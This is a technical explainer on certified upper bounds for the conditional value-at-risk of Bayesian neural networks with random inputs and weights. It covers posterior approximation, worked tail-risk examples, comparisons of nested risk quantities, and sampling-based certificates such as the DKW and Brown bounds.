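# Certified bounds on the tail risk of Bayesian neural networks with random inputs and weights

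## Bayesian networks, random inputs and the average of the worst outcomes

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) computes an output f(x, w) from an input x and weights w, as an ordinary neural network does, but its weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs, and their spread reflects the uncertainty that remains after training. The input may also be random. For example, a camera image contains sensor noise, and the camera's angle may change slightly from day to day. When safety is at stake, the worst outcomes matter more than the average. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, and a certified bound is a number that the CVaR is guaranteed not to exceed.

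### The posterior and how to obtain it

Training a BNN starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data come in. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021), for instance, gives every weight a standard Gaussian prior. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the weights w account for the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data:

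p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The right-hand side is only proportional to the posterior density. To get the density itself, one must divide by the integral of the right-hand side over all weights, which nobody can compute for a network with millions of weights. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, usually in one of three ways.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a list of weight vectors that, in the long run, follow the true posterior. The algorithm treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion over a landscape shaped by the posterior density. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the finite step size of the simulation. This rule needs only a function proportional to the posterior, so HMC doesn't have to compute the integral that normalizes it (*Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021).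 However, HMC takes a lot of computation. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on image and text classifiers with 512 of Google's TPU chips in parallel, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

Even with that much computation, convergence was uneven. Izmailov and colleagues compared independent runs using R-hat, which is close to 1 when the variation between runs is no greater than the variation within them. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 98% on a set of film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. For a loss computed from the network's output, the result for the predictions is more relevant. It is only mildly reassuring about tail risk, though, because R-hat compares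 variances and can miss a disagreement confined to the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, commonly a Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem that takes roughly as much computation as ordinary training. However, the fitted Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot reproduce the many separate peaks of the true posterior. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, a deep ensemble, which is a set of ordinary networks trained from different starting points, gave predictions closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference did.

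Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so that each pass runs a different thinned network, and treats the passes as draws from an approximate posterior. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) list it with HMC and variational inference as a practical way to approximate the posterior.

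The three methods give the analyst different objects to certify. Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights yields an explicit formula, from which one can compute the probability that every weight lies in a given interval. HMC yields a finite list of networks. A calculation over that list applies only to those networks, and extending it to the posterior they were sampled from requires a further argument. Dropout yields a distribution over a finite but very large set of thinned networks, with 2^k members if k units can switch off.

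### Random inputs and a scalar loss

Zhang and colleagues motivate random inputs with images of handwritten digits (the MNIST set) disturbed by Gaussian noise on every pixel, a rotation, or a change of contrast. Each disturbance defines a distribution over inputs. For a rotation, one can draw the angle from an interval, so that a single random number moves all the pixels together. Pixel noise has a separate random component for each pixel, which makes the input distribution high-dimensional. The analyst chooses these distributions, and any certified bound is stated relative to that choice.

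The output f(x, w) is usually a vector, whereas "worst" presupposes an ordering. One therefore computes a scalar loss Z = h(f(x, w)), with larger values worse. In classification the usual choice is the margin:

h(y) = largest wrong-class score − true-class score

If the scores are probabilities, the margin ranges from −1, when the true class has probability 1, to 1, when a wrong class has probability 1. A positive margin means a misclassification. A network that gives the true class 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1 has a margin of −0.5. If it gives the true class 0.3 and another class 0.6, the margin is 0.3. For regression, the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value replaces the margin.

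Zhang and colleagues plotted the margins of a BNN on the disturbed digits and found small bumps of bad outcomes well away from the bulk. Under rotation, the bump lay between about 0.25 and 0.75, which means the network made confident mistakes. Such a bump barely changes the mean margin. When x is drawn from its input distribution and w is drawn independently from the posterior, Z is a single random number with its own distribution, and its CVaR is the joint CVaR.

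### Value-at-risk and CVaR

For a tail fraction α, say 0.05, the value-at-risk (VaR) of a loss Z is the smallest number z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α, which is the (1 − α) quantile of the loss. In this convention, the "5% VaR" is the smallest level that the loss exceeds at most 5% of the time. VaR does not depend on how large the losses above that level are, so adding a thousand to each of them leaves it unchanged.

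CVaR averages the losses in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, proved for arbitrary distributions the formula on which most later work rests:

CVaR(Z) = minimum over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α }

Their α is the confidence level, so a tail fraction of 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.95. In *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020) write the formula with the tail fraction, as above.

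The excess max(Z − t, 0) is the amount by which the loss Z passes the threshold t. Raising t by a tiny amount ε increases the first term by ε and reduces the second by ε · P(Z > t)/α. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a share α of outcomes lies above t, and it reaches its minimum at the VaR. There the formula gives the VaR plus the average excess in the worst share α of outcomes, which equals the average loss in that share. With α = 1 it gives the plain mean.

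CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so if a margin's 5% CVaR is below zero, its 5% VaR is too, and the probability of misclassification is at most 5%. The converse fails because a network can misclassify 3% of draws and still have a positive 5% CVaR if those errors are confident enough.

### Why the definition needs care when outcomes tie

Many papers, that of Zhang and colleagues among them, define CVaR as the mean of the outcomes beyond the quantile, E[Z | Z > VaR]. For a continuous loss this agrees with the formula. It can go wrong when several outcomes tie at the quantile, and ten made-up numbers are enough to show it. Let the losses

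1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10

be equally likely, and let α = 0.2. The worst fifth consists of two outcomes, the 10 and one of the 8s, with an average of 9. The VaR is 8, because six of the ten losses lie at or below 6 and nine lie at or below 8. Only the 10 is strictly beyond the VaR, so the mean beyond the quantile is 10. If one includes the ties, the mean of the four losses at or above 8 is 8.5, which is below the correct value and so of no use as an upper bound. The formula, at t = 8, has an expected excess of 2/10 = 0.2 and gives 8 + 0.2/0.2 = 9.

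If one of the 8s rises to 9, the outcomes are worse, and the correct CVaR rises from 9 to 9.5. The VaR is still 8, but the mean of the losses above it falls from 10 to 9.5 because it now includes the 9 as well as the 10. The arguments used to prove bounds do not work for a quantity that can decrease when a loss grows.

Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the remedy as splitting an atom of probability, so that only 0.1 of the 0.3 at the value 8 belongs to the tail. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) arrive at the same quantity by averaging the quantiles over the tail, and show that "expected shortfall", correctly defined, is another name for CVaR. Ties are common in practice. A loss clipped at a maximum has an atom there, and any finite list of networks run on a finite list of inputs has a discrete loss distribution.

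### An example with an exact answer

Methods can be compared on a network small enough to solve by hand. Let y = wx, where the weight w and the input x are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Let the loss be the output, Z = wx, and let α = 0.05. This example is invented, and its numbers are calculated directly rather than taken from published results.

The distribution function F(z) = P(wx ≤ z) comes from splitting on x. If x ≤ z, which has probability z, the product stays below z whatever w is. If x > z, the product stays below z when w ≤ z/x, which has probability z/x, and integrating z/x from x = z to x = 1 gives −z ln z. The sum is

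F(z) = z(1 − ln z)

with density −ln z. The VaR solves z(1 − ln z) = 0.95. At z = 0.700 the left side is 0.9497 and at z = 0.701 it is 0.9500, so the VaR is about 0.701. The CVaR is the integral of z · (−ln z) from q = 0.701 to 1, divided by 0.05. That integral equals

1/4 + (q²/2) ln q − q²/4 ≈ 0.0399

and the CVaR is about 0.798. For comparison, the mean loss is 0.25 and the largest possible loss is 1.

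The same example shows how the minimisation formula behaves. Integrating 1 − F(z) from t to 1 gives the expected excess over any t between 0 and 1:

E[max(Z − t, 0)] = 1/4 − t + 3t²/4 − (t²/2) ln t

| Threshold t | Expected excess over t | t + excess/0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02414 | 0.983 |
| 0.6 | 0.01195 | 0.839 |
| 0.7 | 0.00489 | 0.798 |
| 0.8 | 0.00141 | 0.828 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 0.903 |
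| 1.0 | 0 | 1.000 |

### Properties that make bounds possible

Because CVaR is a minimum over t, every entry in the last column is a valid upper bound on it. We can therefore bound CVaR without knowing the VaR by fixing any t, bounding the expected excess over it, dividing by α, and adding t. A poor choice of t only makes the bound looser. It is better to guess too high than too low, because the expression rises with a slope of at most 1 above the VaR, while below it the slope can be as steep as 1 − 1/α, which is −19 here. Dividing by α also magnifies any slack in the bound on the expected excess, so an overestimate of 0.001 there adds 0.02 to the bound on CVaR.

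CVaR is also monotone. If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then the excess of Z over any t is at most that of Z′, and the same holds for the minimum over t. We can therefore bound the CVaR of a loss that is hard to analyse by the CVaR of a larger, simpler one. In the example, w never exceeds 1, so wx ≤ x. The worst 5% of a uniform x average 0.975, so this is a correct but loose upper bound on the CVaR of wx. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove monotonicity as one of several properties that together make CVaR a coherent risk measure, which VaR is not.

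A further property concerns errors in the distribution itself, and it needs a notion of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Formally, a coupling of Z and Z′ is a joint distribution under which each has its own correct distribution, and

W1 = infimum over couplings of E|Z − Z′|

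For distributions on the real line, W1 equals the area between the two distribution functions. If two loss distributions are a distance W1 apart, their CVaRs differ by at most W1/α. Because shifting one outcome by a distance d changes its excess over t by at most d, the expected excess changes by at most W1. The expression in the formula therefore changes by at most W1/α for each t, and so does its minimum over t.

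Zhang and colleagues use a version of the bound that starts from the network's output. If h changes at most L times as fast as the output, the CVaR changes by at most L · W1/α. For the margin, L is √2 under Euclidean distance between score vectors, because the margin depends on only two scores at a time. The factor 1/α cannot be improved. If every outcome in the worst 5% rises by 0.1, the distribution moves by only W1 = 0.005 but the CVaR rises by the full 0.1, so an approximation that is accurate for the distribution as a whole can be much less accurate in the tail.

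Mhammedi and colleagues state CVaR in dual form, as the largest mean loss that one can reach by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.05, the reweighting can make bad outcomes up to twenty times as likely as they are under the model.

### Why bounds are needed

Calculus gave an exact answer for wx, but exact computation is intractable for larger networks. The difficulty already appears in a single linear layer with fixed weights. Let a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ be a weighted sum of independent uniform variables with non-negative coefficients. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) prove in *A Comment on “Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems”* that computing the sum's expected excess over a threshold b to high accuracy is #P-hard. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick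 to check, and researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

The proof uses the expected excess to compute volumes. The slope of the expected excess in the threshold b equals the volume of the part of the unit cube where the sum stays below b, minus one, so two sufficiently accurate values of the excess at neighbouring thresholds give that volume. Volumes at k + 1 thresholds can then be used in a system of linear equations to solve a counting problem about the corners of the cube that earlier work had shown to be #P-hard. A 2006 proof by Dyer and Stougie had equated one minus the expected excess with the volume itself. Hanasusanto and colleagues refute this by setting all coefficients and the threshold to 1, which makes the supposed volume negative for four or more variables.

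The theorem is about the expected excess over a given threshold t, but computing CVaR accurately is also hard. The expected excess equals the largest value of α(CVaR − t) over all tail fractions α, so a one-dimensional search would recover it from the CVaRs. This step is elementary but is not in their paper. A BNN makes the problem harder still, because it multiplies random inputs by random weights and passes the results through nonlinear functions.

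The hardness result concerns computing CVaR to within an error that is exponentially small in the number of variables, so it does not show that rougher approximations are hard. Two or three correct digits may take little computation, and random sampling often provides them. But sampling alone gives no guarantee against understating the risk.

### Statistical and deterministic certificates

A statistical certificate is an upper bound on the true CVaR, computed from random draws, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over those draws. To compute it, a method samples N independent pairs of input and weights, runs the network on each, and derives the bound from the N losses. The CVaR of the sample is on average at or below the true value, because the minimisation picks the t that best fits the sample, so a valid method has to add a correction. RAC-BNN, the sampling method of Zhang and colleagues,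 gives a certificate of this kind.

The failure probability δ and the tail fraction α are easy to confuse. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the certificate bounds the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and the procedure that produced it has a probability of at most 0.001 of giving a false bound. The user can't tell from the output whether a particular bound is false. Reducing δ makes the certificate more reliable without changing the quantity it bounds, whereas reducing α changes that quantity to the average of a smaller, worse fraction of outcomes.

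Deterministic certificates are computed over whole sets of weights and inputs, without random draws. One divides the weights and inputs into regions, finds a proven upper bound on the loss in each region, and combines these bounds with the regions' probabilities. The bounds can come from bound propagation, which passes guaranteed lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. In the example, the single region in which w and x both range over [0, 1] gives wx ≤ 1 and hence a CVaR of at most 1. This bound is certain but about 0.2 too high. Finer regions bring it closer to 0.798, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of weights and inputs divided, and a realistic network has many of both.

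Sampling largely avoids that growth because it works on the scalar loss and doesn't divide the weight space. But it can miss rare, very large losses. A loss that is zero except for a one-in-a-billion chance of being a million has a 5% CVaR of 0.02, and a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss the large value. Statistical certificates therefore also need information that sampling cannot provide, such as an upper bound M on the loss. For the margin between class probabilities, M = 1 by construction. Regression error has no automatic bound, so the analyst must prove one, clip the loss, or make an assumption about how fast its tail decays.

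## Deciding which randomness the tail is taken over

The joint CVaR takes the tail over inputs and weights together. Other published quantities take it over only one of the two and replace the other with its average or worst case. The results can differ by a factor of two on the same network at the same tail fraction, so "the CVaR of a BNN" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which randomness the tail covers.

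Two equally likely networks, w₁ and w₂, and two equally likely inputs, x₁ and x₂, are enough to tell these quantities apart. Let the losses be the following invented numbers:

| Loss | x₁ | x₂ | Mean over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| w₂ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mean over networks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### Five quantities

Here h(x, w) is short for the loss h(f(x, w)), and a subscript shows which variable an operation runs over. E_w is the average over the posterior, and CVaR_x is the average over the worst fraction α of inputs. The last column below gives the values for the network y = wx, and all the numbers come from direct calculation.

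| Quantity | Definition | Four losses, α = 1/2 | Four losses, α = 1/4 | wx, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | CVaR_x of E_w[h] | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 |
| b | E_w of CVaR_x[h] | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 |
| c | CVaR_w of E_x[h] | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4875 |
| d | CVaR of h over x and w together | 0.7 | 1 | 0.798 |
| e | CVaR_w of the largest h over inputs in T | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

One can take the tail over the inputs alone by averaging the loss at each input over the BNN's random weights, then looking at the inputs with the highest average loss. This suits a system that processes the same input many times with newly drawn weights, because the high and low losses from different draws then average out.

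The quantity b is the posterior average of each network's CVaR over inputs. If a manufacturer draws one network for each robot in a fleet and never changes it, b is the expected tail loss of a robot picked at random. The PAC-Bayes bound of Mhammedi and colleagues bounds b from above.

The order is reversed in c, which averages each network's loss over inputs and then takes the worst networks. An operator who processes thousands of inputs and can absorb single failures may want c, because it measures how high the long-run average loss could be if the posterior draw is poor. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, minimise a quantity of this form, the posterior CVaR of an expected cost. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the version with rewards "Bayesian epistemic CVaR".

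The joint CVaR, d, is the natural choice for a single use in which neither the input nor the right network is known, such as one landing or one medical scan. Zhang and colleagues also set out to certify this quantity.

Finally, e uses the worst input in the region T for each network drawn from the posterior. A user needs it when an attacker knows the weights, or when no input distribution can be justified. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) bounds a related quantity, the probability that a sampled network is safe at every input in T.

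In the example with four losses, halving α from 1/2 to 1/4 changes only d. The loss of 1 occurs for one of the four pairs, which only the joint tail can isolate. The quantities a, b and c average that loss with a smaller one, and e already equals 1 at α = 1/2.

### Why the quantities are ordered

For every network, loss and tail fraction,

a ≤ b ≤ d ≤ e and c ≤ d,

provided that the input distribution lies entirely inside T. The proofs need only the formula CVaR = min over t of {t + expected excess over t / α}.

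The inequality **a ≤ b** follows from the convexity of CVaR in the loss, which Mhammedi and colleagues use to compare their bound with a weaker one. Let t_w be the threshold that attains the minimum for network w, and let t be the posterior average of these thresholds. Because max(·, 0) is convex, the excess of the average loss over t at any input is at most the average of each network's excess over t_w. Putting t into the formula for a therefore gives at most the posterior average of t_w + E_x[max(h − t_w, 0)]/α, which is b.

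In the table, a and b are equal because both networks do worse on x₂. If w₁'s losses were swapped, to 0.2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, the networks would do worse on different inputs. At α = 1/2, b would remain 0.6 but a would fall to 0.5.

**b ≤ d.** Drawing a network and then an input produces a mixture of the networks' loss distributions. For any fixed t, the mixture's expression is the average of the networks' expressions. Each network's expression is at least its own minimum, so the average is at least b for every t. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) state the general principle that CVaR is concave in the probability distribution because it is a minimum of functions linear in that distribution.

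*Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) uses variance to give the intuition for how CVaR can be convex in one sense and concave in another. Averaging two random losses reduces variability through diversification, whereas throwing a die to choose between two models increases it.

**c ≤ d.** For each network and every t, max(mean loss − t, 0) is at most the mean of max(loss − t, 0), again because max(·, 0) is convex. The inequality still holds after averaging over the posterior and then minimising over t.

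**d ≤ e** follows from monotonicity, because the loss at any input in T is at most the network's largest loss in T. Gaussian pixel noise violates the proviso, because a small share η of inputs falls outside any bounded region. If the loss is at most M, those inputs add at most η(M − t)/α, where t is the threshold used for e. With a margin between −1 and 1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.05, they add at most 0.04.

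Neither b nor c is always larger. If the loss depends only on the input, c is the mean loss and b is the full tail average, and if it depends only on the weights, the reverse is true.

Part of the chain also fails for value-at-risk (VaR), which *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) describes as neither convex nor concave in the probability distribution. Suppose one network has loss 1 on 6% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, while another, equally likely, always has loss 0. Their 5% VaRs are 1 and 0, so b, the average, is 0.5. Over networks and inputs together, a loss of 1 occurs only 3% of the time, so d, the joint VaR, is 0. With CVaR, b is 0.5 and d is 0.6, which is the right order.

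### Uncertainty about the model and noise in the input

The posterior describes epistemic uncertainty, which is what the training data leave unknown about the model. Input noise is aleatoric, meaning that it remains even when the model is known exactly. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) give the example of an automated taxi that must choose a route without knowing the day's traffic. The route through the centre is fastest on average, but it is occasionally extremely slow when bad traffic combines with bad luck at the lights. Much earlier work on uncertain models averaged over the aleatoric uncertainty before applying a risk measure, as c does. Rigter et al. instead optimise the CVaR of the total outcome, which corresponds to d.

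In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary may make outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. Rigter and colleagues also prove that this factor is the product of one factor for the choice of model and another for events within that model. For a BNN with α = 0.05, the adversary could make a bad network four times as likely and a bad input to that network five times as likely. An adversary who may reweight only the posterior reaches c, and one who may reweight only the inputs, separately for each network, reaches b.

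More training data affects the quantities differently. Wu and colleagues prove that, under conditions that make the posterior concentrate on the true parameter, the CVaR of the expected cost approaches the true expected cost at a rate of 1/√n for n observations. At a tail fraction of 0.05, this CVaR is centred about 2.06 standard errors above the true value. If a BNN's posterior similarly concentrates on one function, c falls to that function's mean loss, while a, b and d approach its CVaR over inputs and e approaches its largest loss in T. So c can be low even if the network regularly fails severely on noisy inputs.

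How engineers deploy the network also matters. With Monte Carlo dropout, the weights change from input to input, and the worst 5% of outcomes average d in the long run. If engineers draw one network and keep it, the long-run tail average is that network's own CVaR over inputs. At α = 1/2, this is 0.2 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, while the joint CVaR is 0.7. When engineers keep one network, d measures the risk before that network is drawn.

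### A bound at every input does not bound the joint CVaR

Even if the CVaR over weights is at most B at every input in T, the joint CVaR can exceed B. Consider an invented example with α = 0.2, in which input 1 gives a loss of 1 for a tenth of the networks and 0 for the others, and input 2 gives a loss of 0.5 for every network.

At input 1, half of the worst fifth has loss 1 and the other half has loss 0, so the CVaR is 0.5. At input 2 it is also 0.5. If the two inputs are equally likely, 5% of the pairs have loss 1, 50% have loss 0.5 and 45% have loss 0. The worst fifth consists of all the pairs with loss 1 and a further 15% with loss 0.5, which gives

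(0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.625

The joint tail contains a tenth of the networks at input 1, where only a tenth are bad, and three tenths at input 2, rather than a fifth at each. The example shows that CVaR lacks convex level sets, the property that mixing two distributions with equal risk always leaves the risk unchanged. *Elicitability of Return Risk Measures* (2023) defines this property formally.

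The pointwise bound B also holds for c, because the CVaR of an average over inputs is at most the average of the CVaRs, and for a, because the mean loss at each input is at most the CVaR there. It does not hold for b, which is 0.55 in this example, or e, which is 0.75.

For non-negative losses the error is limited, because a pointwise bound of B implies a joint CVaR of at most 2B. The proof sets t = B in the formula. At each input, at most a fraction α of the networks have losses above B, and these networks contribute at most αB to the mean loss. The expected excess over B is then at most αB at every input, so the formula gives a joint CVaR of at most B + B. A margin can be as low as −1, so one adds 1 to the loss before the calculation and subtracts it afterwards, which gives a bound of 2B + 1. A pointwise margin bound of −0.6 therefore still proves a joint CVaR of at most −0.2, but a bound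 of −0.4 doesn't prove that the joint CVaR is negative.

A tighter repair is to use one threshold for all inputs. The pointwise calculation chooses the best t separately for each input, in this case t = 0 for input 1 and t = 0.5 for input 2, whereas the joint formula allows only one. Fixing t first and then taking the worst input gives

d ≤ t + (largest E_w[max(h(x, w) − t, 0)] over x in T) / α

for every t, because an average over inputs cannot exceed the largest value. At t = 0.5 the expected excess is 0.05 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.05/0.2 = 0.75. The best threshold is t = 4/9, where the two inputs have the same expected excess, and the bound is about 0.722.

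This bound exceeds 0.625 because it holds for every input distribution on T. If input 1 has probability 8/9, the joint CVaR reaches 0.722, so no smaller number would be valid for all distributions. An analyst who knows the input distribution can average the expected excess over inputs instead of taking its largest value. With equal probabilities and t = 0.5, that gives 0.5 + 0.025/0.2 = 0.625, the exact joint CVaR. Neither bound needs to exceed e, since e takes the worst input separately for each network.

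A nested CVaR, which applies CVaR twice, can be smaller than the joint CVaR. For example, it can be taken over inputs for each network's losses, then over the posterior for the resulting numbers. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) examines this construction for decisions made in stages. For wx, the nested value is 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 0.951, which exceeds the joint CVaR. But if inputs and networks exchange roles in the example above, each network has a CVaR of 0.5, so the nested value is 0.5, while the joint CVaR is still 0.625.

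Choosing a different risk measure for the inner or outer step doesn't remove the problem. Shapiro and Li cite earlier results showing that, among coherent risk measures determined by the loss distribution, only the expectation and the maximum can be composed from conditional risk measures of the same kind.

### Estimating an average inside a tail

Independent pairs of input and weights are enough to estimate d, but the other quantities require nested sampling. To estimate c, one draws L networks and N inputs for each network, averages each network's N losses, and takes the CVaR of the L averages. Each average contains sampling error, which spreads the averages out and raises their CVaR, and drawing more networks does not remove this bias.

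With only one input per network, the procedure does no averaging and so estimates the joint CVaR. For wx at α = 0.05, one inner sample therefore gives 0.798 instead of 0.4875, even with unlimited outer samples, and two inner samples give about 0.702.

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, analyse the same problem in finance, where the outer step draws market conditions and the inner step estimates the value of a portfolio under those conditions. For large N and sufficiently smooth distributions, the bias in CVaR is approximately

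f(q) σ²(q) / (2αN)

Here q is the VaR of the true averages, f(q) is their density at q, and σ²(q) is the variance of a single inner sample when the true average equals q. The working paper omits the α from the denominator of the final formula, but the preceding steps require it.

For c in the example wx, the averages w/2 are uniform on [0, 0.5], so their density f is 2. The weight is 0.95 at their VaR, and 0.95x has variance 0.95²/12 ≈ 0.075. The bias with N inner samples is therefore about 1.5/N, or 0.0015 for N = 1000.

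Inner sampling can overstate the CVaR by less when the inner noise is mild compared with the spread of the true averages. In a Gaussian example of Gordy and Juneja, the true loss has variance 1.09, and the loss simulated with N inner samples has variance 1.09 + 1/N. The CVaR of a Gaussian with mean zero is proportional to its standard deviation, so using 16 inner samples overstates it by about 2.8%, and using 64 by about 0.7%.

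Gordy and Juneja also work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between the two steps. The best N grows as the cube root of the budget, and the best L as the two-thirds power. With eight times the budget, the best N doubles, the best L quadruples, and the typical error halves. When one samples pairs for d, four times the budget is normally enough to halve the error.

The direction of the bias depends on the inner operation. An inner mean makes the estimates of a and c too high, which is safe but loosens a bound. For e, the estimate is too low because the largest loss among N sampled inputs is at most the largest loss in T. For b, the sample CVaR of each network is too low on average. With one inner sample per network in the example wx, the procedure gives 0.798 instead of 0.975 for e, and the mean loss of 0.25 instead of 0.4875 for b. Because these errors understate the risk, a certificate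 must include a correction for them as well as for the error from using a finite number of networks.

### Averaging outputs before computing the loss

All five quantities use a loss computed separately for each network. Many BNN systems instead average the networks' outputs and act on the result, and the decision robustness of Wicker and colleagues concerns these averaged predictions. The relevant loss is then h(E_w[f(x, w)]), which generally differs from the posterior-mean loss E_w[h(f(x, w))].

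Two equally likely networks can both misclassify an input that their average classifies correctly. With three possible classes, for example, both networks might give the true class probability 0.4, while one gives the remaining 0.6 to the second class and the other gives it to the third. Each network then misclassifies the input with a margin of 0.2, so the posterior-mean loss is 0.2. The averaged probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which put the true class first with a margin of −0.1.

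The margin and the absolute error in regression are both convex functions of the output, so averaging the outputs first cannot raise the loss at any input. By monotonicity, the CVaR over inputs of the averaged system is at most a and therefore at most d. An upper bound on the joint CVaR therefore also holds for the averaged system, although it may be very loose. A bound for the averaged system does not limit the losses of a single sampled network.

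If the loss isn't convex, even the first of these conclusions can fail. An example is two-class classification with a loss of 1 for a misclassification and 0 otherwise. If one network assigns probability 0.1 to the true class and two others assign it 0.6, the average is about 0.43, so the averaged system misclassifies the input and its loss is 1. Only one of the three networks is wrong, so the posterior-mean loss is 1/3. With this single input and α = 1, the joint CVaR is also 1/3, and a certificate for it would understate the averaged system's loss.

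## Getting an upper bound from samples

A statistical certificate for the joint CVaR is the average of the worst sampled losses plus a margin for sampling error. Its usefulness depends mostly on the inequality used to derive the margin. For y = wx with 10,000 samples, the simplest margin gives an uninformative bound, while a better one gives a bound within 0.02 of the exact CVaR.

The procedure is as follows:

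1. Fix the loss h, the tail fraction α, the failure probability δ, the number of samples N and a ceiling M that the loss can never exceed.
2. For each sample, draw a fresh input and, independently, a fresh weight vector.
3. Run the network on each pair and compute the N losses.
4. Average the αN largest losses to get the empirical CVaR. With N = 10,000 and α = 0.05 these are the 500 largest. If αN is not a whole number, the next loss counts in part.
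5. Add the margin.

### A margin from the distribution function

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the distribution of a sample can stray from the true one. Let F_N(z) be the share of sampled losses at or below z. For any δ up to 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(z) ≥ F_N(z) − ε for every z, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

The true distribution therefore has at most ε more probability above any level than the sample has. The expected excess over t is the area between F and 1 from t up to M, so it is at most the sample's average excess plus ε(M − t). Putting this into the minimisation formula for CVaR, with t equal to the VaR of the sample, gives

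CVaR ≤ empirical CVaR + ε(M − t)/α

Because M − t cannot exceed the range of the loss, a margin of (range/α)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) is always large enough. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) uses this formula for losses between 0 and 1 and divides δ by the number of settings tested.

For losses in [0, 1] with α = δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, ε is 0.0122 and the margin is 0.245. The exact CVaR of wx is 0.798, so the bound is about 1.04, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. With 100,000 samples, the margin falls to 0.077 and the bound to about 0.875.

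Replacing M − t by the full range makes the bound much looser than the inequality requires. In *Concentration inequalities for conditional value at risk* (2019), Thomas and Learned-Miller use the whole curve instead. In effect, their bound moves probability ε from the smallest sampled losses to the ceiling M. The worst 5% then consists of a share ε with loss M and the worst 5% − ε of the sample. For wx at N = 10,000, about a quarter of the tail is at M = 1, and the bound is about 0.866. If ε is at least α, the entire tail is at M and the bound equals M. At α = δ = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 600 samples.

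They originally wrote that this upper bound does not depend on the upper limit of the loss. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrects "upper limit" to "lower limit". A reader who trusted the original sentence might apply the bound to a loss with no upper limit.

### How the margin depends on the tail fraction

The DKW margin grows as 1/α because ε is the same in the tail as in the middle of the distribution, but the share of samples in the tail fluctuates less. With 10,000 samples, the share of losses above the median has a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.0022 for the share above the 5% VaR. An inequality that uses this difference can have a margin proportional to 1/√(αN), where αN is the number of samples in the tail. The full title of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), a paper on scoring tail forecasts, likewise describes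 the number of exceedances as the sample size.

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, obtained this dependence for the upper bound. The margin is

range · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αN))

which is 0.202 at the settings above. The large constant offsets much of the gain. Setting the two margins equal shows that Brown's is smaller only when α < ln(1/δ)/(10 ln(3/δ)), which at δ = 0.05 means a tail fraction below about 0.07.

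Brown's theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded above and below and has a continuous distribution. A clipped loss fails the second condition, but adding independent random noise between 0 and 0.001 to every loss makes the distribution continuous. The noise can only raise the CVaR, so an upper bound for the noisy loss also holds for the original.

According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Wang and Gao (2010) recovered the better dependence on α where Brown's result was weaker, in the bound on how far the estimate can exceed the true CVaR. That bound isn't needed for a safety certificate. Wang and Gao's result also requires limits on both sides.

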